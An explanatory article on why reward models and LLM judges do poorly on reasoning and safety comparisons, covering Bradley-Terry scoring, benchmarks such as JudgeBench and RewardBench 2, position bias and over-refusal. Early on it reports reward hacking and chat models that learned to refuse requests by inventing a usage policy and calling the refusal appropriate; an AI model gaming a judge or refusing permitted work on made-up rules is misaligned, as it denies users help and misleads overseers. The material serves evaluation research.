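# Why reward models and LLM judges fall short on reasoning and safety in pairwise comparisons

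## How automated judges compare two answers

An automated judge is a program that scores or compares the answers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In its simplest task, the pairwise comparison, the judge receives a prompt and two answers and must pick the better one. Human verdicts have traditionally been the gold standard, but people are slow and expensive, and training one model can take more than a million verdicts.

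### What judges are used for

A judge's mistakes matter most in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Training therefore tends to reinforce answers that exploit the judge's blind spots. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate the verdicts of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained chat models on the small judges' scores. When the judges scored answers without reasoning first, the chat models' scores kept rising while the larger model's ratings of them fell, a failure known as reward hacking. Judges that reasoned before scoring produced chat models that the larger model also rated highly. But those chat models had learned to refuse the request, invent a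 usage policy that forbids it, and declare the refusal appropriate. One small model trained this way won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a public test judged by GPT-4.1.

Developers also use judges to choose among finished answers. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers to the same prompt and the user sees only the one the judge scores highest. The model itself does not change. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) had 113 judges each select from 16 candidate answers per prompt, and found a correlation of 0.87 between a judge's score on the paper's test and the quality of the answers it selected. Test scores predicted usefulness much less well in reinforcement learning. Training with middling and high-scoring judges produced similar models, and a high-scoring judge often failed to help when it was built from a different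 base model than the one being trained.

The third use is ranking models. A judge compares two models' answers to a fixed set of prompts, and each model's share of wins determines its place on a leaderboard.

### Reward models

A reward model is a language model modified to output a single numerical score for an answer instead of text. In the usual design, a small extra layer converts the model's internal state at the end of the answer into that score (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers train the model on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they preferred.

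The link between scores and human choices comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If a reward model gives answers 1 and 2 the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the Bradley-Terry probability that people prefer answer 1 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

If a reward model gives two answers scores of 2.0 and 1.0, the modeled probability that the first is preferred is $e^{2}/(e^{2}+e^{1})$, or about $7.39/(7.39+2.72) \approx 0.73$. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability because it depends only on the difference between the scores.

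Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a pair with chosen answer $c$ and rejected answer $r$, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}}$$

The loss is about 0.31 if people chose the answer that scored 2.0, and about 1.31 if they chose the one that scored 1.0. The correction to the model is nearly three times as strong in the second case. Over many thousands of pairs, the model comes to give higher scores to the answers people chose.

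Neither formula has a term for truth or harm. Lambert points out that developers can train with the same loss on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, and the result is still a Bradley-Terry model, but one that has learned from correctness labels. A reward model trained on human preferences learns to predict those preferences, and rather noisily. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the ceiling on accuracy for some older preference datasets at 60 to 70%, because the annotators disagreed with one another.

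A reward model compares two answers by scoring each one separately and choosing the one with the higher score, so their order does not affect the result.

### LLM judges and reasoning judges

An LLM (large language model) judge states its verdict in text. It is often an ordinary chat model with a suitable prompt, though some developers train models specifically for judging. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical prompt, written for GPT-4. The prompt instructs the model to act as an impartial judge of two assistants, A and B, and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It also tells the model not to be influenced by the length of the answers, their order or the assistants' names. The user's question and both answers follow. The model must write a short comparison and end with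 a letter in a fixed format: A, B, or C for a tie. A program then reads the letter.

Accuracy is one item of six on that list, with no instruction to put it first. Harm is not on the list at all.

*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) sorts judging setups by their input (one answer, two, or a longer list) and their output (a score, a ranking or a selection). LLM judges and reward models now overlap, because an LLM judge can also grade answers one at a time, and its verdicts can serve as the training signal in reinforcement learning. They still differ in pairwise use, where an LLM judge's prompt has to show one answer first. Many LLM judges favour the answer in a particular position (position bias), so careful testers show each pair in both orders and combine the verdicts (two-order scoring).

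A reasoning judge is an LLM judge that writes out extended reasoning before its verdict. It may work through the problem, check steps and go back over a doubtful one, which is much more than the short comparison in the prompt above. Liu and colleagues built one by training a small model to reproduce the reasoning and scores of gpt-oss-120b, then using reinforcement learning to reward it for scores close to the larger model's. *JURIST* (2026), a coding judge, learns from a rule that rewards the correct final selection and needs no examples of good reasoning to copy.

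The extra text takes computing time to generate and seems to help mainly when the answers themselves involve reasoning. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compared the same small open models with their reasoning mode on and off on three tests of judges, and found the largest gains in reasoning-heavy subjects.

### Preference, correctness and safety pairs

What a comparison tests depends on where its label comes from.

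The label on a preference pair marks the answer people liked more. Suppose a user wants a two-line birthday message for a colleague. One answer is warm and includes a small joke, while the other is stiff and formal. Most annotators choose the first, so it is labeled as preferred. Another group of annotators might choose the second, and neither group would be wrong.

A correctness pair has one verified correct answer and one incorrect answer. Suppose a coat costs 40 euros after a 20% discount, and the question is what it cost before. The first answer starts with a friendly restatement of the question, then uses numbered steps to calculate 20% of 40 as 8, add it to 40, and give 48 euros in bold. The second answer is just "40 / 0.8 = 50, so 50 euros." The second is correct, since 20% off 50 is 40, but the first is better written, and a hurried reader might well vote for it.

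Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue in *JudgeBench* that human votes are a weak standard on hard problems, because people tend to prefer the answer that looks more plausible or is simply longer. They propose that a judge should check first whether an answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and consider style only if both answers pass. If the question asks for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" beats "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't answer the question, and "Madrid" beats both even if it is clumsily worded.

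In a safety pair, the label marks the answer that is safer or handles a sensitive request properly. If a user asks how to read a partner's messages without the partner finding out, an answer that declines and suggests ways to raise the worry with the partner is labelled better than one that gives clear instructions. If the user had asked how to recover messages from their own old phone, the refusal would be the worse answer. Declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal. A judge that always prefers refusals would get the first pair right and the second wrong.

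Safety labels depend on someone's policy, unlike the answer to a math problem. In one *RewardBench 2* example, a user asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. Malik and colleagues label the refusal as correct, citing the risk of infection and scarring, but many reasonable people would prefer the guide, perhaps with a paragraph on sterile needles.

### Accuracy and chance

The usual measure of a judge is accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it picks the answer labelled as better. A judge that does so in 140 of 200 pairs has an accuracy of 70%.

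An accuracy figure means little without the chance level, which is 50% when a judge picks between two answers. In most of their test, Malik and colleagues use one correct answer among four, where guessing earns 25%. An accuracy of 60% is therefore weak on pairs but respectable on sets of four. Sets of four are also harder for a judge that does better than guessing. If a judge prefers the correct answer to each wrong one 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it would prefer the correct answer to all three only about 51% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, which makes the drop smaller. Some researchers instead report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

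Scores on small tests are noisy. On 350 pairs, a judge that guesses at random will score between about 45% and 55% nineteen times out of twenty, so a score of 54% is hard to tell from guessing.

### How human agreement became the standard test

In 2023, chatbots were improving in ways that existing tests did not measure, since most of those tests used questions with short, checkable answers. Zheng and colleagues therefore created MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, from writing and roleplay to mathematics and coding. They collected answers from six models and about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better, cast by 58 people, mostly graduate students. Then they had GPT-4 judge the same comparisons.

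Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time on the first part of the questions, while the voters agreed with one another 81% of the time. On about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares anonymous chatbots, its agreement rate was 87%. GPT-4 appeared to match people as well as people matched each other, at low cost, and LLM judges quickly became common in evaluation and then in training. Agreement with human preference became the usual evidence that a judge worked.

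GPT-4's high agreement with people came partly from lopsided comparisons. Agreement was about 70% when the two models were evenly matched and approached 100% when one was far stronger. With ties counted, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The human labels were not entirely firm, since voters who had disagreed with GPT-4 were willing to change their choice in 34% of cases after seeing its explanation.

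The label was the human vote, even in the three of eight categories that covered reasoning, mathematics and coding, so a judge got credit for sharing the voters' mistakes. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that their study "largely neglects safety" and combines accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single measure. They also tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten mathematics questions, each in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials. In one example, a bookshop bill comes to 280 dollars. GPT-4 got the total right when asked directly, but as a judge it endorsed an answer of 295.

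Tests with other labels followed in 2024. Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench, which scores reward models separately on chat, safety and reasoning. Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench from 350 pairs labeled for correctness. GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing on it, far below the 85% in the MT-Bench study, which used an older OpenAI model. The comparison is slightly unfair because GPT-4o had written both answers in every JudgeBench pair, so the questions were ones it was known to get wrong some of the time.

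A judge can agree with people about as often as they agree with each other and still be unreliable at identifying the correct solution. It may also be unreliable at identifying the safe answer, though that depends on whose idea of safety the labels follow. The questions are where and why judges do worse on reasoning and safety than on general preference, by how much, and whether the gaps measured in 2024 still hold for the judges of 2026.

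## Building and scoring comparisons that test reasoning

The main difficulty in building a correctness pair is the wrong solution. If it is longer than the right one or laid out differently, a judge can tell them apart without checking any steps, so a high score is weak evidence that the judge can follow reasoning.

### RewardBench's maths and code pairs

Lambert and colleagues put 1,431 such pairs into the reasoning part of RewardBench. Each of the 447 maths pairs contains a reference solution written by a person and a faulty solution from PRM800K, a public dataset of model-written maths. The other 984 pairs cover 164 programming tasks in six languages, and each contains a working program and a buggy one. The two programs often differ by only one or two tokens (the words or symbols a model reads). Maths and code count equally in the score.

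On the first leaderboard, reasoning scores ranged from 35%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, to 97.3%. The top scorer, a small reward model called ArmoRM, got 96.9% on ordinary chat pairs, so it had no reasoning gap on this test. Many other models did, including RM-Mistral-7B, which also scored 96.9% on chat but only 77.0% on reasoning. Within months, though, most of the leading models scored above 95%, and the test could hardly separate them.

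RewardBench's correct and incorrect maths solutions differ in style, as Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*. People wrote the correct solutions, which tend to be shorter and less detailed than the incorrect ones written by models. *AceMath* (2024), a paper on training maths models, suggests that this difference may partly explain the scores above 95%. A judge could score well by preferring the solution with fewer steps, a shortcut that *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also mentions.

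Kim and colleagues built a replacement, RewardMATH, which compares a correct solution, rewritten by GPT-4, with nine wrong solutions from models. Most reward models scored about 30% or less. Guessing would score 10%, so the format explains part of the drop, but probably not most of it. A judge that is right on 95% of pairs, with independent errors, would rank the correct solution above all nine wrong ones about 63% of the time ($0.95^9 \approx 0.63$), and more often if its errors cluster.

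Tan and colleagues also suspected contamination, meaning that test material had entered the judges' training data. Developers often train reward models on PRM800K, the source of the maths pairs. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) checked part of this on their own two reward models, which then ranked first and seventh on RewardBench. After the RewardBench team warned them that about 5,000 prompts in their training data might overlap with the test, they removed the affected pairs and retrained the models. Reasoning accuracy rose from 96.2% to 96.7% for the smaller model and from 96.1% to 98.1% for the larger one. Removing every remaining match made almost no further difference.

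The scores should have dropped if familiar prompts had been inflating them. But the experiment covers only the last stage of training, and the same problems may have appeared earlier in the training of the underlying language models. Contamination is still possible, though there is better evidence for the difference in style.

### How JudgeBench makes its pairs

Tan and colleagues started from the idea that a model which answers a question correctly only some of the time will also struggle to tell its own right and wrong answers apart. Their procedure turns any set of questions with checkable answers into pairs:

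1. They took exam questions from MMLU-Pro (college level, up to ten options each), logic puzzles and competition maths from LiveBench, and programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench.
2. GPT-4o answered each question several times. For MMLU-Pro it wrote 7,000 answers to 1,400 questions, or five per question.
3. A program graded the answers. For the exam, logic and maths questions, GPT-4o-mini graded them a second time, and the researchers threw out any answer on which the two graders disagreed.
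4. They dropped every question that GPT-4o had always got right or always got wrong. Of the 1,400 exam questions, 347 survived.
5. They paired a correct answer with an incorrect one for each remaining question, and sampled from the exam pairs to balance the subjects. That left 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on coding.

The second grader in step 3 helps keep correct answers from being labelled incorrect because of a formatting slip. On one exam question, GPT-4o had to choose the muscle that works hardest when the jaw moves to the right, then write the letter of its choice five times. It chose the correct option, I, but wrote "IIIIi", and the program marked it wrong. If this response had been used as the "incorrect" answer in a pair, a judge could have identified it only by noticing the lower-case letter.

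A set of 350 pairs is small, so Tan and colleagues enlarged the knowledge part from 154 pairs to 770 and retested six judges. The judges' ranking stayed the same, though some scores changed by about four points.

### Why one model writes both answers

Tan and colleagues give three reasons not to pair correct answers from strong models with incorrect ones from weak models, even though such pairs would be easier to collect. A weak model's mistakes may be too obvious, each model has a recognisable style, and LLM judges tend to favour their own text. When GPT-4o writes all the answers, the correct ones average 562 tokens and the incorrect ones 561, so favouring longer answers doesn't help a judge pick the correct one.

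GPT-4o is at a disadvantage when it judges pairs it wrote itself. To measure this effect, Tan and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a second set of 270 pairs. Claude's accuracy fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o's accuracy also fell, from 56.6% on its own pairs to 53.9% on Claude's, though that was still the best result on Claude's set. Tan and colleagues conclude that Claude's pairs are harder in general.

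A rough calculation can separate the two effects mixed together in those numbers, if we assume that judging its own answers lowers every model's score by the same number of points and that Claude's pairs are harder for every judge by a fixed amount. The four scores then imply a handicap of about 8 points for judging one's own answers, and adjusting for both effects puts the two judges within a point of each other. On this estimate, Claude's lead over GPT-4o on JudgeBench comes almost entirely from who wrote the answers. The sets are too small for a precise estimate, but a ranking should leave out the model that wrote the pairs. Judges that had written neither set were separated by similar gaps on both.

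Malik and colleagues later found that reward models also slightly favor text from the language model they were built on. For most of RewardBench 2, they took the opposite approach and mixed answers from many models so that no model family would benefit much, but this means the answers in each set differ more in style.

### Why the order of the answers matters

For many LLM judges, position bias determines a large share of verdicts. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges compare 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When the judges had to choose a winner, swapping the order reversed the verdict in between 24% of pairs for gpt-oss-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found a wider range among small models, from 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 76.2% for Llama 3 8B.

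A judge that chose at random would reverse its verdict on about half of the pairs when the order of the responses is swapped, so a reversal rate near 50% could reflect random choice. A much higher rate points to a bias toward one position. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini chose the same position in both orders for 78.7% of the pairs in one dataset.

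Judges most often favour the first answer, but some favour the second. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined 908 comparisons of summaries on which Claude Haiku 4.5 gave conflicting verdicts when the order of the summaries was swapped. The model chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 of them, and whichever came first both times in just one. A correction that assumes a preference for the first answer would make such a judge worse.

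The order in which a judge sees two answers affects its verdict most when the answers are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found the same when judges predicted which of two texts teachers would consider easier for students. JudgeBench's pairs are close by design, since both answers come from the same model and are similar in length and style, so showing each pair in only one order would measure a judge's accuracy poorly.

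### Two-order scoring and its chance level

Tan and colleagues therefore test LLM judges on each pair of answers in both orders. A judge gets credit if it picks the correct answer in both orders, or picks it in one order and calls a tie in the other. Two ties or contradictory verdicts count as an error.

This rule changes what guessing is worth. Take a judge that ignores the content, never calls a tie, and picks whichever answer comes first with probability $f$. When the correct answer comes first, the judge picks it with probability $f$. After the swap, it picks it with probability $1-f$. If the two guesses are independent, the chance of getting credit is

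$$P(\text{credit}) = f(1-f)$$

A judge that flips a fair coin has $f = 0.5$ and scores 25%. A judge that always picks the first answer has $f = 1$ and scores 0%, although it would score 50% on a test that showed each pair once in random order.

The formula fits Mistral 7B, one of the weakest judges on JudgeBench, quite well. With a plain prompt, Mistral picked the first answer 624 times out of 700, so $f$ is about 0.89. The formula predicts a score of about 10%, and Mistral scored 7.4%.

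Allowing ties raises the chance level a little. A judge that picks the first answer, the second answer or a tie with equal probability gets credit in three of the nine possible combinations, or 33%. This is the highest score expected from guessing at any rate of ties, provided the judge picks the first and second answers equally often.

The order of the answers doesn't affect a reward model's scores. If those scores are random, the model still ranks the correct answer higher in half of the pairs and gets credit for each of them, so its chance level is 50%.

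An LLM judge can also score 50% without understanding the answers, as long as it picks the same one in both orders. A judge that always picked the answer with more headings would do this and be right about half the time. In general, if a judge never declares a tie and its choices are unrelated to correctness, its expected score is half the share of pairs on which it is consistent. The expected score is therefore 25% for the coin, 0 for the judge that always picks the first answer, and 50% for the reward model.

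Consistency is therefore worth reporting alongside accuracy. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* counts four outcomes separately: the same winner twice, a tie twice, a reversal, and a tie in one order only. JudgeBench's rule counts a tie in one order only as a success or a failure, depending on the verdict in the other order. However, in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, a judge's overall consistency only weakly predicted how well it ranked the texts.

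### The first JudgeBench results

GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt that asked only which answer was better. It scored 56.6% with a fuller prompt that told it to write its own answer first, compare both candidates with that answer, and then choose among five verdicts, including a tie. Some of the gain may come from the tie option, since a tie and a correct verdict together earn credit. With the fuller prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 40.9%. Five reward models scored between 59.4% and 64.3%.

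These figures are dated, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini soon reached 81%. GPT-4o scored well above chance, even though the questions were chosen because it answered them unreliably. An LLM judge that guesses independently in each order would score 25%, or up to 33% with ties. Tan and colleagues compared GPT-4o with 50% instead and concluded that strong models like it perform "just slightly better than random guessing", a conclusion people still repeat. The phrase fits the reward models better, since their chance level is 50% and four of the five scored exactly that on the 42 coding pairs.

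The same mistake makes reward models look stronger than LLM judges. Tan and colleagues report that reward models generally did better, with Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 64.3%. But LLM judges lose credit whenever they contradict themselves, which reward models can't do.

Skywork also made an LLM judge with 70 billion parameters, and for this one the published figures allow a fairer comparison. It scored 57.4% and contradicted itself on 18.3% of pairs. Shown each pair once, in random order, it would be right on all of the first group and on half of the second:

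$$57.4\% + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 18.3\% \approx 66.6\%$$

That is slightly above the best reward model, but in the official table it is seven points below. It was right on 70% of the pairs where it gave the same verdict twice.

Very low scores need a similar check before anyone blames poor reasoning. PandaLM, an early judge built on a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 13.1%, but it had called a tie in 479 of 700 showings. Its input limit was also only about 2,000 tokens, so Tan and colleagues had to cut off the beginnings of long answers.

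JudgeBench was nevertheless harder than earlier tests, and its strict scoring does not explain the difference. Tan and colleagues ran five models on JudgeBench and four earlier tests, including MT-Bench, using the same prompt and two-order rule throughout. The best score on JudgeBench was 64%, lower than the best score on any of the others. This is better evidence of the difference than comparing JudgeBench's scores with the agreement rates from the original MT-Bench study. JudgeBench also separated the judges well, with the strongest of the five scoring 31 points above the weakest.

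### One correct answer among four

For most of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues replaced pairs of answers with sets of four, to leave more room between chance and the scores of strong judges. The format also makes the comparison between reward models and LLM judges fairer, because both gain the same from guessing. The LLM judges still had a small advantage, because Malik and colleagues tried two prompts on each and reported the better result. One prompt asked for the best of the four answers, and the other asked for a separate rating of each answer from 1 to 10.

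About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions that people had typed into a chatbot, which reduces the risk of contamination, but these questions have no answer key. For the maths part, Malik and colleagues had eight models each answer every question five times, and took the most common final answer as provisionally correct. A small language model then marked each solution against that answer. The researchers chose one correct and three incorrect solutions per question, then checked all 183 sets by hand because automatic graders make mistakes when answers differ in rounding or units.

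The manual check matters a good deal because a majority of models can agree on a wrong answer. The procedure probably also favours easier questions, on which models tend to agree. In one such question, a triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°, and the judge must find the solution whose answer is "acute". One wrong solution includes the claim that 80° is greater than 90°.

The factuality part has 475 prompts and weaker labels. Some of the wrong answers contain mistakes a model made unprompted, while others come from models told to insert subtle errors. GPT-4o labeled each answer as accurate or inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four, and Malik and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of sets on which the two models disagreed. People only spot-checked the rest, so the labels can still contain errors that both models missed. The unprompted mistakes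 were harder for reward models to catch than the planted ones.

The part on precise instructions adds a rule to each of 160 prompts, such as answering without the letter "u", and a program checks which answers obey it. All four answers to a prompt come from the same model. If they came from different models, a judge might have to compare a good answer that breaks the rule with a poor one that obeys it, and it is not obvious which should win.

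The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each judge picked the correct answer, for some of the judges that Malik and colleagues tested. The last column, Focus, covers ordinary requests where the wrong answers drift off topic.

| Judge | Type | Maths | Factuality | Precise instructions | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 89.8 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 80.5 |
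| Gemini 2.5 Flash | LLM judge | 85.2 | 67.4 | 57.5 | 84.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 77.6 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 98.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LLM judge | 74.9 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 86.2 |
| LMUnit (Qwen2.5 72B) | LLM judge | 72.7 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 96.8 |

The best reward model shows the expected gap, scoring 98.4% on staying on topic and 77.6% on maths. Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the reverse, scoring higher on maths than on any other subject in the table. Every judge listed scored lowest on precise instructions, even though a short program can check whether a response follows them. The two Gemini models lead in maths but trail the other three judges on factuality. "Reasoning" and "correctness" evidently cover several skills, and a judge that is good at one may be mediocre at another.

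### When every answer is correct

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) removed wrong answers from the reasoning comparisons. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differed in style, such as formality, length or technicality. Zhou and Li then prompted a model to rewrite the request so that only one of the four answers would suit it. For example, a terse legal definition of armed robbery suits a request for precise wording, while a chatty explanation suits a request for a teenagers' workshop. For maths and code, they used a program to verify that the answers were correct.

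The best reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, picked the suitable answer in 65.9% of reasoning pairs, compared with 73.1% in chat and 73.2% in safety. When it had to find the best of all four answers, it succeeded 42.0% of the time in reasoning and 56.1% in chat. The answers contain no errors, so the gap of about seven points on pairs can't come from a failure to spot them, though it resembles the familiar weakness in reasoning. Zhou and Li think that derivations and code leave less room for style, which makes the four answers harder to tell apart.

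They also reworded each request twice without changing its meaning. Qwen3-235B, a large LLM judge that ranked all four answers at once, gave the same ranking for all three wordings in only 16% of cases, while the best reward model did so in 58%. An LLM judge's verdict can therefore change with the wording of the request as well as the order of the answers, though neither is relevant to which answer is better.

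One older reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, has taken all four tests.

| Test | Chance level | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, reasoning | 50% | 96.2% | Liu, Zeng and colleagues |
| JudgeBench, all pairs | 50% | 62.3% | Tan and colleagues |
| RewardBench 2, maths | 25% | 62.8% | Malik and colleagues |
| RMGAP, reasoning | 50% | 61.9% | Zhou and Li |

The last three scores are almost the same but mean different things. On JudgeBench, where the model compares two similar-looking answers, one of them wrong, it scores 12 points above guessing. On RewardBench 2, it scores 38 points above guessing, but it has to pick the correct answer over three wrong ones that are often easier to catch. On RMGAP, it again scores 12 points above guessing, but all the answers are correct, and it errs only in choosing which one suits the request.

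## Building comparisons that test safety

A safety score can measure at least three abilities: preferring refusals of harmful requests, marking down over-refusal, and picking the less harmful answer when both comply with a questionable request. A judge may have one without the others. Suppose a user asks how to get onto a neighbour's Wi-Fi. One answer explains in general terms why old routers are insecure, and the other lists the commands to type. Neither answer refuses, so a judge that only favours refusals has no basis for choosing between them.

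A judge that always prefers refusals would score 100% on the harmful requests, 0% on the harmless ones and about 50% on pairs where neither answer refuses, so its overall score would depend entirely on the proportion of each in the test.

Many judges have to handle both unsafe and benign requests with a single instruction. *Two to Tango* (2026) instructs its judge to choose the response that is "safer and still appropriately helpful", which means refusing unsafe requests and not over-refusing benign ones. That is a sensible way to choose a response, but such a judge's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how many requests of each kind the test contains.

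A model's refusal rate is also a poor measure of its safety. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested four chat models on Chinese safety questions. Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.5 gave far fewer unsafe answers than DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5, and refusal rates did not explain the difference. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) treats over-refusal as a separate failure, which stronger safety training can make worse.

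### RewardBench's safety pairs

The safety part of RewardBench has 740 pairs in five sets. The better answer is a refusal in four of the sets and a helpful reply in the fifth. The fifth set comes from XSTest, a public collection of prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. The table shows how often, in percent, three of the models that Lambert and colleagues tested picked the better answer.

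| Set | Pairs | Better answer | ArmoRM | Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | UltraRM-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 100 | Refusal | 93.0 | 93.0 | 18.0 |
| Offensive requests | 100 | Refusal | 97.0 | 83.0 | 21.0 |
| XSTest, should refuse | 154 | Refusal | 100.0 | 80.5 | 66.2 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 136 | Refusal | 79.4 | 90.4 | 37.5 |
| XSTest, should respond | 250 | Help | 87.2 | 41.6 | 94.8 |

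ArmoRM does well on both tasks. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat tends to refuse everything, while UltraRM-13B tends to answer everything, even most of the dangerous requests. Lambert and colleagues attribute UltraRM's failure to a focus on helpfulness without a strong notion of safety.

The average hides most of this, because a judge that always preferred refusals, without reading the request, would be right on 490 of the 740 pairs, or 66%. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat is right on about 71% if each set is weighted by its size, only five points better. (Its published safety score is 76.3%, so the leaderboard evidently weighted the sets differently.)

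In 2024, 19 of the 20 leading open models on this test's first leaderboard scored lower on safety than on ordinary chat pairs. But all 20 scored higher on safety than on chat pairs chosen to trick judges, so the size of the safety gap depends on which chat pairs are used for the comparison.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, showed three Qwen3 models each RewardBench pair in both orders. On safety, the model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 47.8%, the 1.7-billion model 71.6% and the 4-billion model 84.2%. If the smallest model's score is an average over both orders, it is consistent with guessing, though the paper calls it worse than random. A judge that guessed independently each of the 1,480 times it saw a pair would score between about 47.5% and 52.5% in 95% of cases.

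Letting the small model reason first made almost no difference (48.1%), while seven worked examples raised its score to 58.0%. A rubric lowered the score to 44.0%, a change that is harder to attribute to chance. This happened even though the researchers wrote a separate rubric for each set, which should have given the judge a strong hint about whether to expect a refusal. A judge that always preferred the compliant answer would score 34%, so the rubric may have pushed the model toward compliant answers, but the overall score isn't enough to confirm this.

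### RewardBench 2 and its scores

For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues adapted 450 prompts from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should decline in whole or in part. They left out four categories where people disagree about what a model should do: subjective matters, underspecified questions, requests for formats the model can't handle, and requests that treat the model as a person. GPT-4o then checked the answers against a rubric for each remaining category. Some rubrics accept a partial refusal. The researchers also checked every example by hand.

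Bad answers were scarce because most recent models refused the requests that CoCoNot labels as ones to refuse. Malik and colleagues therefore added weaker models and some with few safety restrictions, such as Dolphin 2.0 Mistral 7B. They also used hidden instructions to keep models from refusing. For requests about private information, they instructed the model to make something up, so a "leaked" home address in one of these answers is invented.

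Each prompt comes with one refusal and three answers that comply, so chance is again 25%.

The results contradict the common claim that judges are weak on safety. The 15 reward models in the paper's table of leading judges score 88% to 97% on safety but only 62% to 78% on maths. Some score higher on safety than on staying on topic, the part of the test closest to ordinary chat, and others score lower, but the two scores are always within about six points of each other.

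Most LLM judges also score higher on safety than on maths. Claude Opus 4, for example, scores 89.5% on safety and 74.9% on maths. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only one of the 21 judges in the table that scores lower on safety (88.1%) than on maths (89.8%). With 450 safety prompts and 183 maths prompts, that 1.7-point difference could easily be chance. Malik and colleagues also warn that the companies' safety filters may have blocked some of the safety requests, in which case the LLM judges lost points on comparisons they never made.

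### Is a refusal simply easy to recognise?

A judge can probably do well on RewardBench 2's safety comparisons largely by recognizing refusals. The correct answer is the one refusal among four responses, and an apology or a similar cue often gives it away. A judge that always ranked refusals first would score close to 100% without considering the request. The test has almost no items that would expose such a judge, because it lacks a matching set of harmless requests where refusal is wrong.

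The choice of training data also matters more for safety than for maths. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from five small language models on each of two preference datasets, Skywork and Tulu. For every model, training on Skywork gave a safety score 5 to 9 points higher than training on Tulu. On maths, neither dataset was consistently better. We would expect this if a good safety score depends mostly on having seen the right kind of refusal in training, whereas maths requires some ability to follow the solution.

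Recognising a refusal is different from preferring it, however. UltraRM could presumably tell the refusals in RewardBench from the dangerous answers, since they look nothing alike, yet it chose the dangerous answer 82% of the time. A score of 95% on RewardBench 2 therefore shows that a judge ranks refusals above harmful compliance, but not whether it would also prefer a refusal when the question is harmless, such as one about killing a computer process. ArmoRM's score of 87.2% on XSTest's harmless questions, and the 93.6% scored by another reward model, Starling-RM-34B, show that judges in 2024 could already prefer refusals for harmful requests and answers for harmless ones.

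### RMB: harder choices, softer labels

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is a test in which spotting the refusal is often not enough to pick the better answer. Its harmlessness part has 1,021 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, sorted into 12 scenarios. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots. Fourteen language models answered them. For each prompt, GPT-4 listed five features of a good answer, then used them to rate every answer on a five-point scale.

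The researchers paired answers whose ratings differed by less than 2.5 points. Some pairs contain two harmless answers, one of which is better. For example, a flat refusal may be right for a request about violent crime, but someone who mentions self-harm also needs some care. The graded scale also allows pairs in which both answers comply but one does less damage.

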